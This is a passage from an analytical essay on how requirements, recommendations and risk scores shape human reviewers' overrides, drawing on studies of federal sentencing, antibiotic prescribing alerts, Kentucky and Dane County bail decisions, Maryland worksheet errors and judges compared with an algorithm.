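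That 5 percent probably means five percentage points, which is close to the fall in Stith's figures. Five percent of an 18 percent rate would be less than one point, and each departure prevented would then have to add more than 18 years in prison to raise the average by two months, which is not believable. Even with a fall of five points, each prevented departure would have to add 40 months, so some of the rise probably had other causes, such as smaller departures or tougher charging by prosecutors. Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered prosecutors that summer to pursue the most serious offense they could readily prove.

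The amendment may not have caused the whole fall. The wider departure rate peaked at 18.3 percent in fiscal year 2001 and had already dropped to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2002. In May 2002 a Minnesota judge, James Rosenbaum, testified to Congress about drug sentences under the guidelines, and the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee responded with months of criticism and threats to investigate the judge's sentences. Stith suggests that this episode may have influenced judges at least as much as the amendment. Annual figures can't settle this, because more than half of fiscal year 2002 had passed before Rosenbaum testified. Stith was also a lead signatory of a letter from law professors opposing the bill, but the figures showing the earlier drop come from the Commission.

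If Stith is right, judges changed their sentences because they feared that a politician would single them out, before any new rule bound them. A drafter who wants reviewers to exercise judgment should therefore be careful about publishing overrides by name. Publishing them by office and showing the individual figures to someone who can look at the cases is safer.

When overriding a recommendation is difficult, people also have a reason to change the facts behind it. Under the guidelines, the prosecution and defense could agree on a smaller quantity of drugs or leave out a weapon, which lowered the recommended range and made a departure unnecessary. Stith cites a 1992 study, based on interviews with prosecutors, that found prosecutors did not fully apply the guidelines' aggravating factors in about a third of cases. Freeborn and Hartmann looked for similar adjustments by judges after the Feeney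 Amendment and found no evidence of them.

Officials who have to judge an answer, such as whether a defendant has "verified" an address, can likewise use that answer to shift a risk score instead of overriding it. An agency that makes overrides harder should check afterwards whether scores have begun to bunch just to one side of the cut-off.

### A written reason without a score

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics do not help. The recommendation against this comes from a guideline rather than a risk score, which makes it easier to see the effect of requiring reasons on its own. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different combinations of interventions for 18 months.

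In one intervention, a doctor who began to prescribe an antibiotic for such an infection saw a list of other treatments and could ignore it. In another, the doctor was asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record stated that none was given. In a third, doctors received e-mails comparing their prescribing with that of their best-performing peers.

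| Practices | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |

The written justification had a statistically significant effect and the suggestions did not. The two estimates differ by only two points, though, which is too little to conclude that justifications work and suggestions don't. The trial is still good evidence that having to write a sentence that colleagues may read can change what professionals do, even when nobody can refuse them.

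The controls improved by 11 points with no intervention, and a smaller pilot of the same three ideas shows how misleading such an improvement can be. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate for infections that did not warrant antibiotics fell from 24.7 percent to 5.2 percent in a year, but found no significant relationship between that fall and any of the interventions. The fall may have been due to an educational module that all the clinicians had completed beforehand, or they may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study. With so little inappropriate prescribing left, the pilot could hardly have detected a further reduction. An agency that introduced a justification form alongside a training course would probably credit the form with whatever the course achieved.

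### When the software refuses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists used to call any clinician who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept ordering both. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a heavier burden than the phone call. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the full results in 2010.

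The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals and divided 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners into two groups. For one group, the ordering system blocked orders for the second drug and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other group continued to receive phone calls from pharmacists.

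The block changed many orders. After 57 percent of 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5 percent of the 148 logged orders that would have triggered an alert. The reordering rate was therefore about half as high with the block, at 43 percent compared with 86.5 percent. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians facing the block were 88 percent less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in the odds.

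The university's ethics board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether the control group should have to go without it, but it stopped the trial early after four patients had treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment at all. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The investigators found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 involved in the alerts.

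The trial's main measure counted a clinician as responding well if she did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who gave up on a drug her patient needed would have counted as a success. It is therefore dangerous to judge the burden of an override by whether clinicians comply. Nobody had counted the bleeds the block prevented, so the trial does not show that the block did more harm than good.

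The effect was also greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Even a block becomes less effective if reviewers learn the way around it or stop reading the warning.

How much harm an override requirement does depends on what happens to the person while the reviewer meets it. A school can take a week to write its reason with little harm to the pupil. But a patient goes without the drug until someone reaches the pharmacy, and a defendant waits in jail until a supervisor approves the release. In urgent cases it is better to let the override take effect at once and review it the next day. In the hospital, this would have let some dangerous drug combinations begin, but it would probably have prevented at least some of the delays.

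### Designing the form

An override should be easy to justify for a reviewer who knows something the score leaves out, and hard for one who doesn't. The wording of the form can help. A tick-box takes seconds to complete and lets the agency count the reasons, but it also shows every reviewer which reasons will be accepted. In Kentucky, the phrase "flight risk" gave judges a similar ready-made reason without a tick-box, though it only restates the judge's conclusion and the score already measures the risk of missing court. Free text takes longer to write, and somebody has to read it.

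A sensible compromise is to give reviewers a short list of grounds, then require one sentence naming a fact about the case that the score does not include. That sentence takes a minute to write if the reviewer has such a fact, but is hard to write from a feeling alone.

When the drafter already knows of a good reason to override, that reason should have its own quick route. The hospital had such an exception for preventing pneumonia, and clinicians used it for only seven of the 194 alerts, so they can't have been claiming it routinely to avoid a telephone call.

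Who reads the reasons for overrides matters as much as the form. A supervisor who gets blamed for a bad release but not for a needless detention will discourage only the overrides that lead to release, as ICE's supervisors seem to have done. The reader should see overrides of both kinds and a sample of cases in which the reviewer followed the recommendation. Someone should also be able to change the rule in response. If a third of the reasons in a year mention the same missing fact, the agency should add that fact to the score or write an exception, so that reviewers don't have to keep explaining it.

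Most rules require a reason only from reviewers who disagree, as British immigration officials and Polish job-center clerks have found. Agreeing is then the easiest choice for a reviewer who has not read the file. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that advantage, but it takes much more time, and reviewers soon resort to stock phrases. If reviewers override 20 of 100 cases and each reason takes ten minutes to write, explaining every decision takes 1,000 minutes, compared with 200 for the overrides alone.

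A quicker method is for the software to require a reason for one agreement in ten, chosen at random after the reviewer has committed to a decision. This adds only 80 minutes. Overriding still takes more effort than agreeing, but a reviewer who agrees with everything without reading the cases will regularly have to explain one of them.

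## Separating the effect of the rule from the effect of the score

Agencies usually introduce a risk score and a rule for using it at the same time. If judges then release more people, they may have learned something from the score, or they may be following the rule. The agency's records look the same either way. An agency that wrongly credits the score could spend years refining it when changing the rule would have been enough.

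Most field studies can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the score. The Dane County trial gave judges both the Public Safety Assessment's scores and its recommendation, or neither. ICE changed its flight-risk scoring in the same update that removed release from its recommendations. In laboratory studies, researchers can show people a prediction without a rule. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports one such study in which participants changed their own predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But those participants were making predictions, not setting bail, and nobody would blame them for a bad prediction.

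To separate the effects, a researcher needs a place where reviewers already had the score and only the rule changed. Kentucky came close in June 2011, when House Bill 463 began to recommend lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions made there between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013. Throughout that period, the state calculated the score the same way and judges could hear the risk level.

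### One model, two predictions

As before, let *p* be the chance that a defendant on lenient bail misses court or is arrested again, and *q* the chance that a defendant given money bail can't pay and stays in jail. This time, *M* and *D* are what misconduct and detention cost the judge. In Albright's model, she grants lenient bail when

*pM* < *qD*

If the recommendation only conveys information, it changes none of the four quantities, because judges could already hear the risk level. The law should then have had no effect on bail decisions.

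If the recommendation reduces the judge's blame for misconduct, *M* falls for low- and moderate-risk defendants, so she accepts a higher *p*. With the earlier figures, where *D* is 40 percent of *M* and half of the defendants can't pay, removing a quarter of the blame raises her limit from 20 percent to about 27 percent. Her treatment of high-risk defendants should not change, because the law recommended nothing for them.

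A rise in lenient bail among only low- and moderate-risk defendants would therefore be evidence against the idea that recommendations only give judges information. But it would not prove that blame is the reason, because a judge might follow a recommendation out of a belief that she should respect the legislature's wishes. The law also required judges to give a reason for setting money bail against the recommendation. If *W* is the burden of giving a reason, the judge grants lenient bail when *pM* < *qD* + *W*, which raises her limit just as a fall in *M* does.

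The duty to give a reason for overriding the recommendation began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same cases, so any estimate of the recommendation's effect from the Kentucky data includes the effect of having to say a few words to override it. In a November 2024 abstract, Albright attributed the results to "reputational cover" for judges. A reworded abstract refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is easier to defend because it could include the effort of giving a reason.

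### The average effect

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law, adjusting for the judge, county, charge, exact score and other characteristics. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the cases that received the recommendation, from a base of 31 percent. That is an increase of about half. (The paper's table gives 16 to 17 points and 142,466 cases, possibly because the text and the table come from different drafts.)

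Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13, with lenient bail rising by about 10 to 20 percentage points. At a score of 0, it rose by 14.8 points from 60 percent, an increase of a quarter. At 13, it rose by 10.1 points from 18 percent, an increase of more than half. The recommendation therefore changed more decisions per hundred cases at 0, although the proportional increase was larger at 13. A drafter who cites a percentage from this study should also give the starting rate.

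The 15 points probably overstate the recommendation's effect. Before the law, discussing the risk level was optional, and some judges may have decided without it. Those judges started getting the level and the recommendation at the same time, in June 2011, which is the problem Albright was trying to avoid. If hearing "low" or "moderate" reassured them, part of the 15 points is due to the score.

### The jump between 13 and 14 points

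A narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the high-risk line. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common for those just below it. That gap is large for defendants who pose nearly the same risk, since judges granted lenient bail in only 16 percent of cases with a score of 14.

Only part of that gap comes from the recommendation. The label also changes at the line, from moderate to high, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from about 40 percent to about 60. Both differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, and Albright estimates that the gap was then 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 39 percent on the base of 16.

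Economists call this method differences-in-discontinuities. It assumes that the other differences at the line had the same effect in both periods, and it is only as reliable as the less certain of the two gaps, which in Kentucky is the gap from before the law. Albright had less than three months of data from that period, and few defendants in it had high scores. For example, only 22 scored 18.

In the raw rates, the gap before the law was probably about 2 points, smaller than Albright's estimate of 6.5. Judges were then granting lenient bail in 18 percent of cases with a score of 13. The rate at 14 was probably about 16 percent, since Albright reports that rates above the line were nearly identical before and after the law. Albright's estimate is higher, probably because it comes from trends fitted through several scores on each side of the line. If 2 points is closer to the truth, the recommendation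 added almost 11 points, near the 10.1 that the other method gives for a score of 13. The estimate of 6.2 may therefore be too low.

### Correcting for judges who hadn't used the levels

Judges didn't have to use the risk levels before the law took effect, which creates an error in the other direction. If some judges ignored the levels, the earlier gap reflects only part of the label's effect, and subtracting that gap leaves some of the effect in the 6.2 points.

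Let *E* be the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* the effect of the difference in felony records. Let *u* be the share of cases in which judges used the risk level before the law. Then, in percentage points:

- After the law, *E* + *L* + *F* = 12.7
- Before the law, *uL* + *F* = 6.5
- The difference is *E* + (1 − *u*)*L* = 6.2

If judges had always used the risk levels, *u* would be 1 and the recommendation's effect would be the full 6.2 points. Albright estimates *u* from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, which falls between scores of 5 and 6. The law recommended lenient bail for both levels, so the label changes at this cutoff but the recommendation does not.

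| Line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

After the law, every judge was supposed to consider the level, so the gap of 9.9 points is the label's full effect at the lower line. The gap before the law was 7.9 points, or 80 percent of that, which implies that judges had not used the level in about one case in five.

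With *u* at 0.80, the gap before the law also limits how large *L* can be. Hearing "high" and seeing more felony convictions should make judges stricter, if they have any effect, so neither *L* nor *F* should be negative. *L* is therefore largest when *F* is zero, at 6.5 divided by 0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect is then 6.2 minus a fifth of 8.1, or 4.6 points. If *L* is zero, the effect is 6.2 points. On the base of 16 percent, those effects are increases of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

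This is the main result in Albright's April 2025 paper, and it is lower than in earlier versions. Albright estimated the increase for these marginal cases at 50 percent in a March 2024 draft and at 40 percent in the November 2024 abstract. McKay's article, published in January 2025 but based on a September 2024 version, still gives 50 percent for defendants just below the line. In the April 2025 paper, 50 percent is the average increase for all low- and moderate-risk cases, before any correction.

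The correction assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both lines, and that those who ignored them would have responded like the rest if they had used them. It also assumes that the recommendation was equally persuasive for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If it was slightly more persuasive for low-risk defendants, that would explain some of the 2.0 points, and judges would have used the levels in more than 80 percent of cases. The 2.0 points are also not statistically significant, so 80 percent is a rough figure.

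In a study of the same law, Stevenson reports that many judges had ignored the tool before 2011, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent figure. To work out how much this matters, we can set *F* to zero, which makes the recommendation's effect smallest. The effect is then 12.7 − 6.5/*u*.

| Share of cases in which judges used the level before the law | Smallest effect of the recommendation |
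|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 points |
| 80% | 4.6 points |
| 70% | 3.4 points |
| 60% | 1.9 points |
| 51% | about zero |

So the effect can disappear only if judges had used the levels in about half of cases or fewer. Even then, some of it remains if felony convictions affected bail enough. For example, if the difference in felony records explains 3 of the 6.5 points, the recommendation still adds 2.7 points if judges used the levels in 50 percent of cases, and about 1 point if they used them in 40 percent. "Many judges" could easily mean a fifth or a third of them, so Stevenson's report probably doesn't overturn the result. But if the 6.5 figure is right, the report is a good reason to prefer the lower half of Albright's range.

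### Defendants with no risk factors

Albright's other check avoids most of this arithmetic. It looks at the roughly 7 percent of cases in which the defendant was charged only with misdemeanors and scored 0, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge can tell within seconds of the telephone call that such a defendant is low risk, so the label should add almost no information. Lenient bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 66 percent. The estimate implies that judges stopped requiring money bail for about 15 of the 34 in every 100 such defendants who had faced it before the law.

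The model may explain why judges had set money bail for so many harmless people. If a defendant can easily pay, *q* is close to zero, so money bail has almost no downside for the judge and still protects her if something goes wrong. Even a small reduction in blame, or the small effort of giving a reason, could then change her decision.

This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper that the recommendation did more than inform, and it doesn't depend on the 80 percent estimate. But a label can protect a judge even when she learns nothing from it, because if a released defendant is arrested again, she can point out that the state had rated him low risk. Some judges may have gained that protection in June 2011, when the law made them consider the risk level. The comparison group, high-risk defendants, also has little in common with people arrested for the first time on a minor charge. Any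 other change that summer that affected only minor cases would distort the estimate, though Albright rules out the most obvious candidate by excluding the citation offenses.

### Does the rule matter more than the score?

The evidence that Kentucky's recommendation changed decisions is good. The evidence that it changed them *more than the score did* is much weaker.

At the line between low and moderate risk, the label alone changed lenient bail by 9.9 points, more than the 4.6 to 6.2 points that Albright attributes to the recommendation at the upper line. The label's effect at the upper line is between 0 and 8.1 points. The larger it is, the smaller the recommendation's effect must be, and the two are equal at about 5.2 points. The recommendation has the larger effect only if the difference in felony records explains at least 2.4 points of the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The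 share of defendants with a felony conviction differs by only 20 points across the line, so for that to happen, a conviction would have to lower a defendant's chance of lenient bail by about 12 points. That would be a strong effect where the average chance is under 20 percent, though it isn't impossible.

The comparison is very different if the gap before the law was about 2 points, as the raw rates suggest. The label's effect at the upper line would then be at most 2.5 points, and the recommendation's at least 10. Less than three months of data, with few high-risk defendants, isn't enough to tell which estimate of the gap is right.

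The recommendation appears to matter more than the risk label when one counts all the decisions affected. It applied to about 90 of every 100 cases, so an average effect of 15 percentage points means 13 or 14 additional lenient decisions per 100 cases, or slightly fewer after allowing for judges who were new to the risk levels. Moving the boundary between low and moderate risk by one point on the score would change the label only for defendants with one particular score. If 8 cases in 100 have that score, an effect of 10 percentage points changes fewer than one decision per 100 cases.

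However, this comparison is uneven, because the recommendation applied in nearly every case and the new label in only a few. A fairer test of the score would compare hearing any risk level with hearing none. Albright can't estimate that effect, because Kentucky's judges had access to risk levels throughout the study.

Counting the total number of lenient decisions also favors the rule, because the total can miss changes in who receives them. A score mainly helps a reviewer tell people apart, so it may lead her to release ten people she would have held and hold ten she would have released. That changes the outcome for twenty people but leaves the release rate the same. Virginia's sentencing tool seems to have worked partly in this way. The share of eligible offenders diverted from prison or jail barely changed, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences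 and people with lower scores shorter ones, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The tool also came with a recommendation for the lowest-risk offenders, so this redistribution can't be attributed to the score alone.

It is also debatable whether a label is part of the score. Defendants with 5 and 6 points pose almost the same risk. If Kentucky had labeled everyone with up to 6 points low risk, judges would probably have granted lenient bail to more people with 6 points, even though the checklist and its predictions would have been identical. Officials choose the cut-off for a label, just as they choose the cut-off for a recommendation. A drafter who counts labels as part of the rule can reasonably say that the rule had a large effect in Kentucky, but one who counts them as part of the score has no firm basis for saying whether the rule or the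 score had the larger effect near the cut-offs.

Kentucky's judges also had unusually little other information. They decided by telephone, without the defendant present, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Both the label and the recommendation may matter less in a full hearing, where lawyers argue about the facts. The estimates end in June 2013, before much of the law's effect had faded.

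### Maryland's mistaken worksheets

Clerical errors in Maryland allowed a test that doesn't depend on a change in the law. The state's sentencing guidelines are advisory. During the period studied, a judge who departed from them did not have to file a reason, and no court reviewed the departure. Lawyers or probation agents fill in a worksheet with one score for the seriousness of the crime and another for the offender's history, then look up the recommended range in a grid. Drug, violent and property crimes have separate grids, each with 48 to 120 cells.

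Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 men aged 18 to 35 whom the state's circuit courts sentenced on a single charge between 2001 and 2004. Where the figures disagreed, interns checked the original worksheets. About 10 percent of all the cases contained a mistake. Someone had copied the wrong range from the grid in 1,588 instances, given a wrong seriousness score in 100 and added incorrectly in 26. So in most of these cases, the judge had correct scores but an incorrect recommendation.

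The mistakes could be large. The correct recommendation averaged 45 months. Recommendations that were too high exceeded the correct figure by an average of 27 months, and those that were too low fell short by an average of 18. The median errors, 12 and 11 months, are more typical. The table shows how many days each recommended month added to or took off the sentence.

| Type of crime | Each month correctly recommended | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
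|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +11.8 days | about +6 | about −6 |
| Violent | +21.5 days | +12.6 | −21.7 |
| Property | about +13 days | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

If a man was convicted of a drug crime and his worksheet was 12 months too high, he could therefore expect about 72 extra days. For a violent crime, the same mistake added about 150 days, and a worksheet 12 months too low removed about 260 days.

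Like adherence, the first column of the table can reflect agreement as well as influence, because a judge and a sentencing commission can independently conclude that one crime deserves more prison time than another. Judges have no such independent reason to agree with a mistaken month. For drug crimes, a mistaken month had about half the effect of a correct month, which suggests that about half of the guidelines' apparent influence was real. The true share could be higher, since judges presumably noticed and disregarded some of the mistakes.

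This design also avoids a weakness of the Kentucky study. Maryland's judges did not have to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, so the effort of overriding can't explain why they followed mistaken ones. The design is less useful for determining whether judges follow a recommendation because it informs them or because they fear blame for departing from it. A judge may learn from the recommended range what sentence is typical for a crime and adopt it for that reason, even if she has no fear of criticism.

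Bushway and colleagues suggest that mistakes had no detectable effect in property cases because most judges had handled many such cases in lower courts and already knew what sentence they wanted. This is plausible, but familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Mistakes still affected drug sentences, even though jurisdictions in the study had on average 297 earlier convictions in the same year for the same drug offense, compared with about 10 for a property offense. The estimate for property recommendations that were too low is also too imprecise to rule out that judges responded to those mistakes as much as to correct recommendations.

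Most of the worksheet errors look like the work of people unused to the form. Errors were rarer for common offenses, and in drug cases defense lawyers, who completed relatively few worksheets, had a higher error rate than probation agents. But some errors might have been deliberate. Lawyers who had agreed on a sentence could have written a range to match it, in which case the sentence caused the error. That would help explain why defendants had pleaded guilty in almost 80 percent of the cases where the recommendation was too high, compared with about 70 percent of those with correct worksheets.

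Bushway and colleagues also assigned imaginary errors at random to 1,752 correct worksheets and repeated the analysis. They found no significant discounting of the imaginary extra months, so the method itself doesn't seem to create the discount they found for real ones. But this test can't show what lawyers had agreed in private.

The effect on time served was smaller. In drug cases, each month added by mistake led to only about three more days in prison. In violent and property cases, Bushway and colleagues could not detect any effect. Parole boards decide when many prisoners leave, and they have later information about the person's behavior. As with Kentucky's bail orders, a recommendation can affect a judge's order more than the time someone is locked up.

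The mistakes in Maryland are also a practical reason for agencies to check their recommendations. Judges caught or resisted some of them, but in violent cases they followed recommendations that were too low as closely as correct ones. An automated lookup would have prevented most of the mistakes, because the scores needed to find the right range were already on the page.

### A checklist for designing the test

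An agency that is about to introduce a score can learn far more than Kentucky did if it plans the test beforehand.

1. Decide which parts to separate. A reviewer may receive a number, a label, a recommendation and a duty to give reasons. To find out what the recommendation adds, everyone in the test must see the same score and label, and only some should see the recommendation.

2. Introduce the score at least a year before the recommendation. Keep the formula and labels fixed throughout, and record whether the reviewer actually saw or heard the score in each case. Such a record would have spared Albright the need to estimate the 80 percent.

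3. Put the recommendation's cut-off away from any boundary between labels. Kentucky changed both at 14 points. If the state had recommended lenient bail only up to 10 points, in the middle of the moderate range, the label would have been the same on both sides. Check past cases first to make sure that nothing else, such as felony records, changes abruptly at the chosen score.

4. Randomize if the law allows it. One group of cases could have the score alone, a second the score and recommendation, and a third the score, recommendation and a duty to justify overrides. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in lenient bail from 16 to 22 percent, the agency needs about 670 cases in each group. It needs more if a few reviewers decide most of the cases, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

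5. If randomization is impossible, introduce the duty to give reasons on a different date from the recommendation, ideally several months later. Stagger both dates across counties or offices, so that a change in the law or the caseload doesn't coincide with the new rule everywhere.

6. Record how many of each reviewer's cases carry a recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) finds in simulations that the measured effect depends on how these cases are shared out among judges. A pilot in which each judge sees a recommendation once a week may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when she sees one in every case.

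7. Report the accuracy of the tool alongside the effect. The same simulations assume that judges respond less to recommendations that are often wrong, so a test with a poor tool would underestimate the effect of a better one. An agency that later improves the tool should repeat the test.

8. Look for natural variation in what the reviewer sees, but don't plant mistakes in real cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment in college admissions that separated the effect of an algorithmic input's value from the effect of its presence, without leaving applicants worse off than they would otherwise have been. An agency can also keep a log of recommendations that later proved to be miscalculated. It should correct those cases as soon as it finds them, and it can still use the original decisions to measure how far reviewers followed the error.

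## Judging whether closer adherence makes decisions better

Following recommendations more closely improves decisions only if the overrides it prevents would have been worse than the recommendations. That depends on whether reviewers have useful information that the score leaves out, and on how much harm each kind of error does. Closer adherence can also carry mistakes into decisions, as when Maryland's judges changed some sentences because of a clerical error on a worksheet.

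Suppose a judge releases 20 people whom the tool recommended detaining, and police arrest six of them again. The overrides spared 14 people a needless detention but led to six new arrests. Whether they did more good than harm depends on how bad a new arrest is compared with a needless detention, which more data can't settle. If a new arrest is twice as bad, the overrides did slightly more good than harm (14 against 12), but if it is three times as bad, they did more harm than good (14 against 18).

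The data are also incomplete. When a judge detains someone against a recommendation of release, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. The outcomes that an agency does see are easy to misread. In one large city, defendants whom judges released against a recommendation of detention were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with the tool. Because the tool recommends detention for riskier people, this gap could appear even if judges had released only the safest of them.

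### How 62 judges compared with an algorithm

The figure comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases, all with the top score for new criminal activity. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. The two kinds of override nearly canceled out, so judges released 83 percent of defendants, about as many as the tool recommended.

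A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, there would have been if she had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the designers but ranks defendants as the score does would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

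Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their behavior on release is unknown. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random within a shift. They took all defendants below a certain score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height at that point estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone below that score had been released. Repeating this for many scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

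About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The share of judges who did worse was 91 percent when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated social cost, so a focus on preventing the worst crimes does not explain the result. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 also reports the 90 percent figure.

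They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This could happen if judges detained safer people than they released, and the figures imply that they did. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13 (15.9 percent) committed misconduct. The extended line implies that about 15 would have done so if judges had released all 100. The 17 people in jail would therefore have added fewer than two, a rate of about 9 percent.

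The claim about random release is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released is 14.7 percent, with a standard error of 1.0. If the true rate were 15.9 percent, just over one standard error higher, the people in jail would have been as risky as those released. The researchers say that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate per released person, but the number of people committing misconduct would still rise.

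### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm, so their overrides did carry information that the score lacked. They are hard to spot from outside. The better judges overrode about as often as the rest, and neither experience, political party nor a law degree predicted who they were. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. (The better group in these comparisons is somewhat wider than the top tenth, because it includes every judge whose estimated chance of underperforming was below 90 percent.)

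Both groups gave similar weight to the facts that go into the score but differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

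The weaker judges also reacted more to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Prediction may not explain all of the better judges' advantage. At the same risk score, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If these conditions prevent misconduct, they account for part of the advantage, and an automatic rule that released the same people without them would do worse than the comparison suggests. Money bail could also have an effect, since missed court dates rose when Kentucky's automatic program removed it.

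A drafter can't just exempt the good judges from the rule, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. This is true even though performance persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of a judge's cases after allowing for statistical noise. Making overrides more burdensome for everyone could easily discourage good and bad judges alike, since both override equally often. Restricting the grounds for overriding is more promising. A drafter could write the override form so that judges can't give "no telephone number" as a reason to detain someone, but can give a treatment place as a reason to release him.

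### The judge and the tool in Dane County

The Dane County trial supports a more favorable view of judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout with a recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Chance therefore decided which cases came with a recommendation. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case. Defense lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or criminal record.

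The table uses the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report for 1,891 cases.

| Share of cases | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge set a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the recommendation reduced both kinds of disagreement but barely changed the total amount of cash bail. It also did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

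The researchers could measure that change even though they never saw how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gave each half of the trial about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to two more of these people per hundred cases in one half than in the other, she must have given unnecessary cash bail to two fewer.

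One reason for the lack of improvement may be that recommendations mostly change close decisions. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, but the court commissioner called the decision "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the assessment. In such cases, neither option is much better than the other, so the choice can't affect the average outcome much.

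In the trial's final report, Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suggest this was because the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County and because only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

### Would the recommendations have done better alone?

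No court in the trial followed the tool automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed on its own. An example with partly invented numbers illustrates the calculation. In every 100 cases, the judge set a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail in about 21, and set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond in about nine. Suppose that police rearrested the defendants in six of those 21 cases. Following the tool would have imposed cash bail on those six defendants, but also, unnecessarily, on the other 15.

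Nobody knows how the nine would have behaved on signature bonds. If none of them would have been arrested again, following the tool would have avoided nine unnecessary cash bails and produced the same total number of errors as the judge made (15 − 6 − 9 = 0). If all nine would have been arrested again, following the tool would have produced 18 more errors (15 − 6 + 9).

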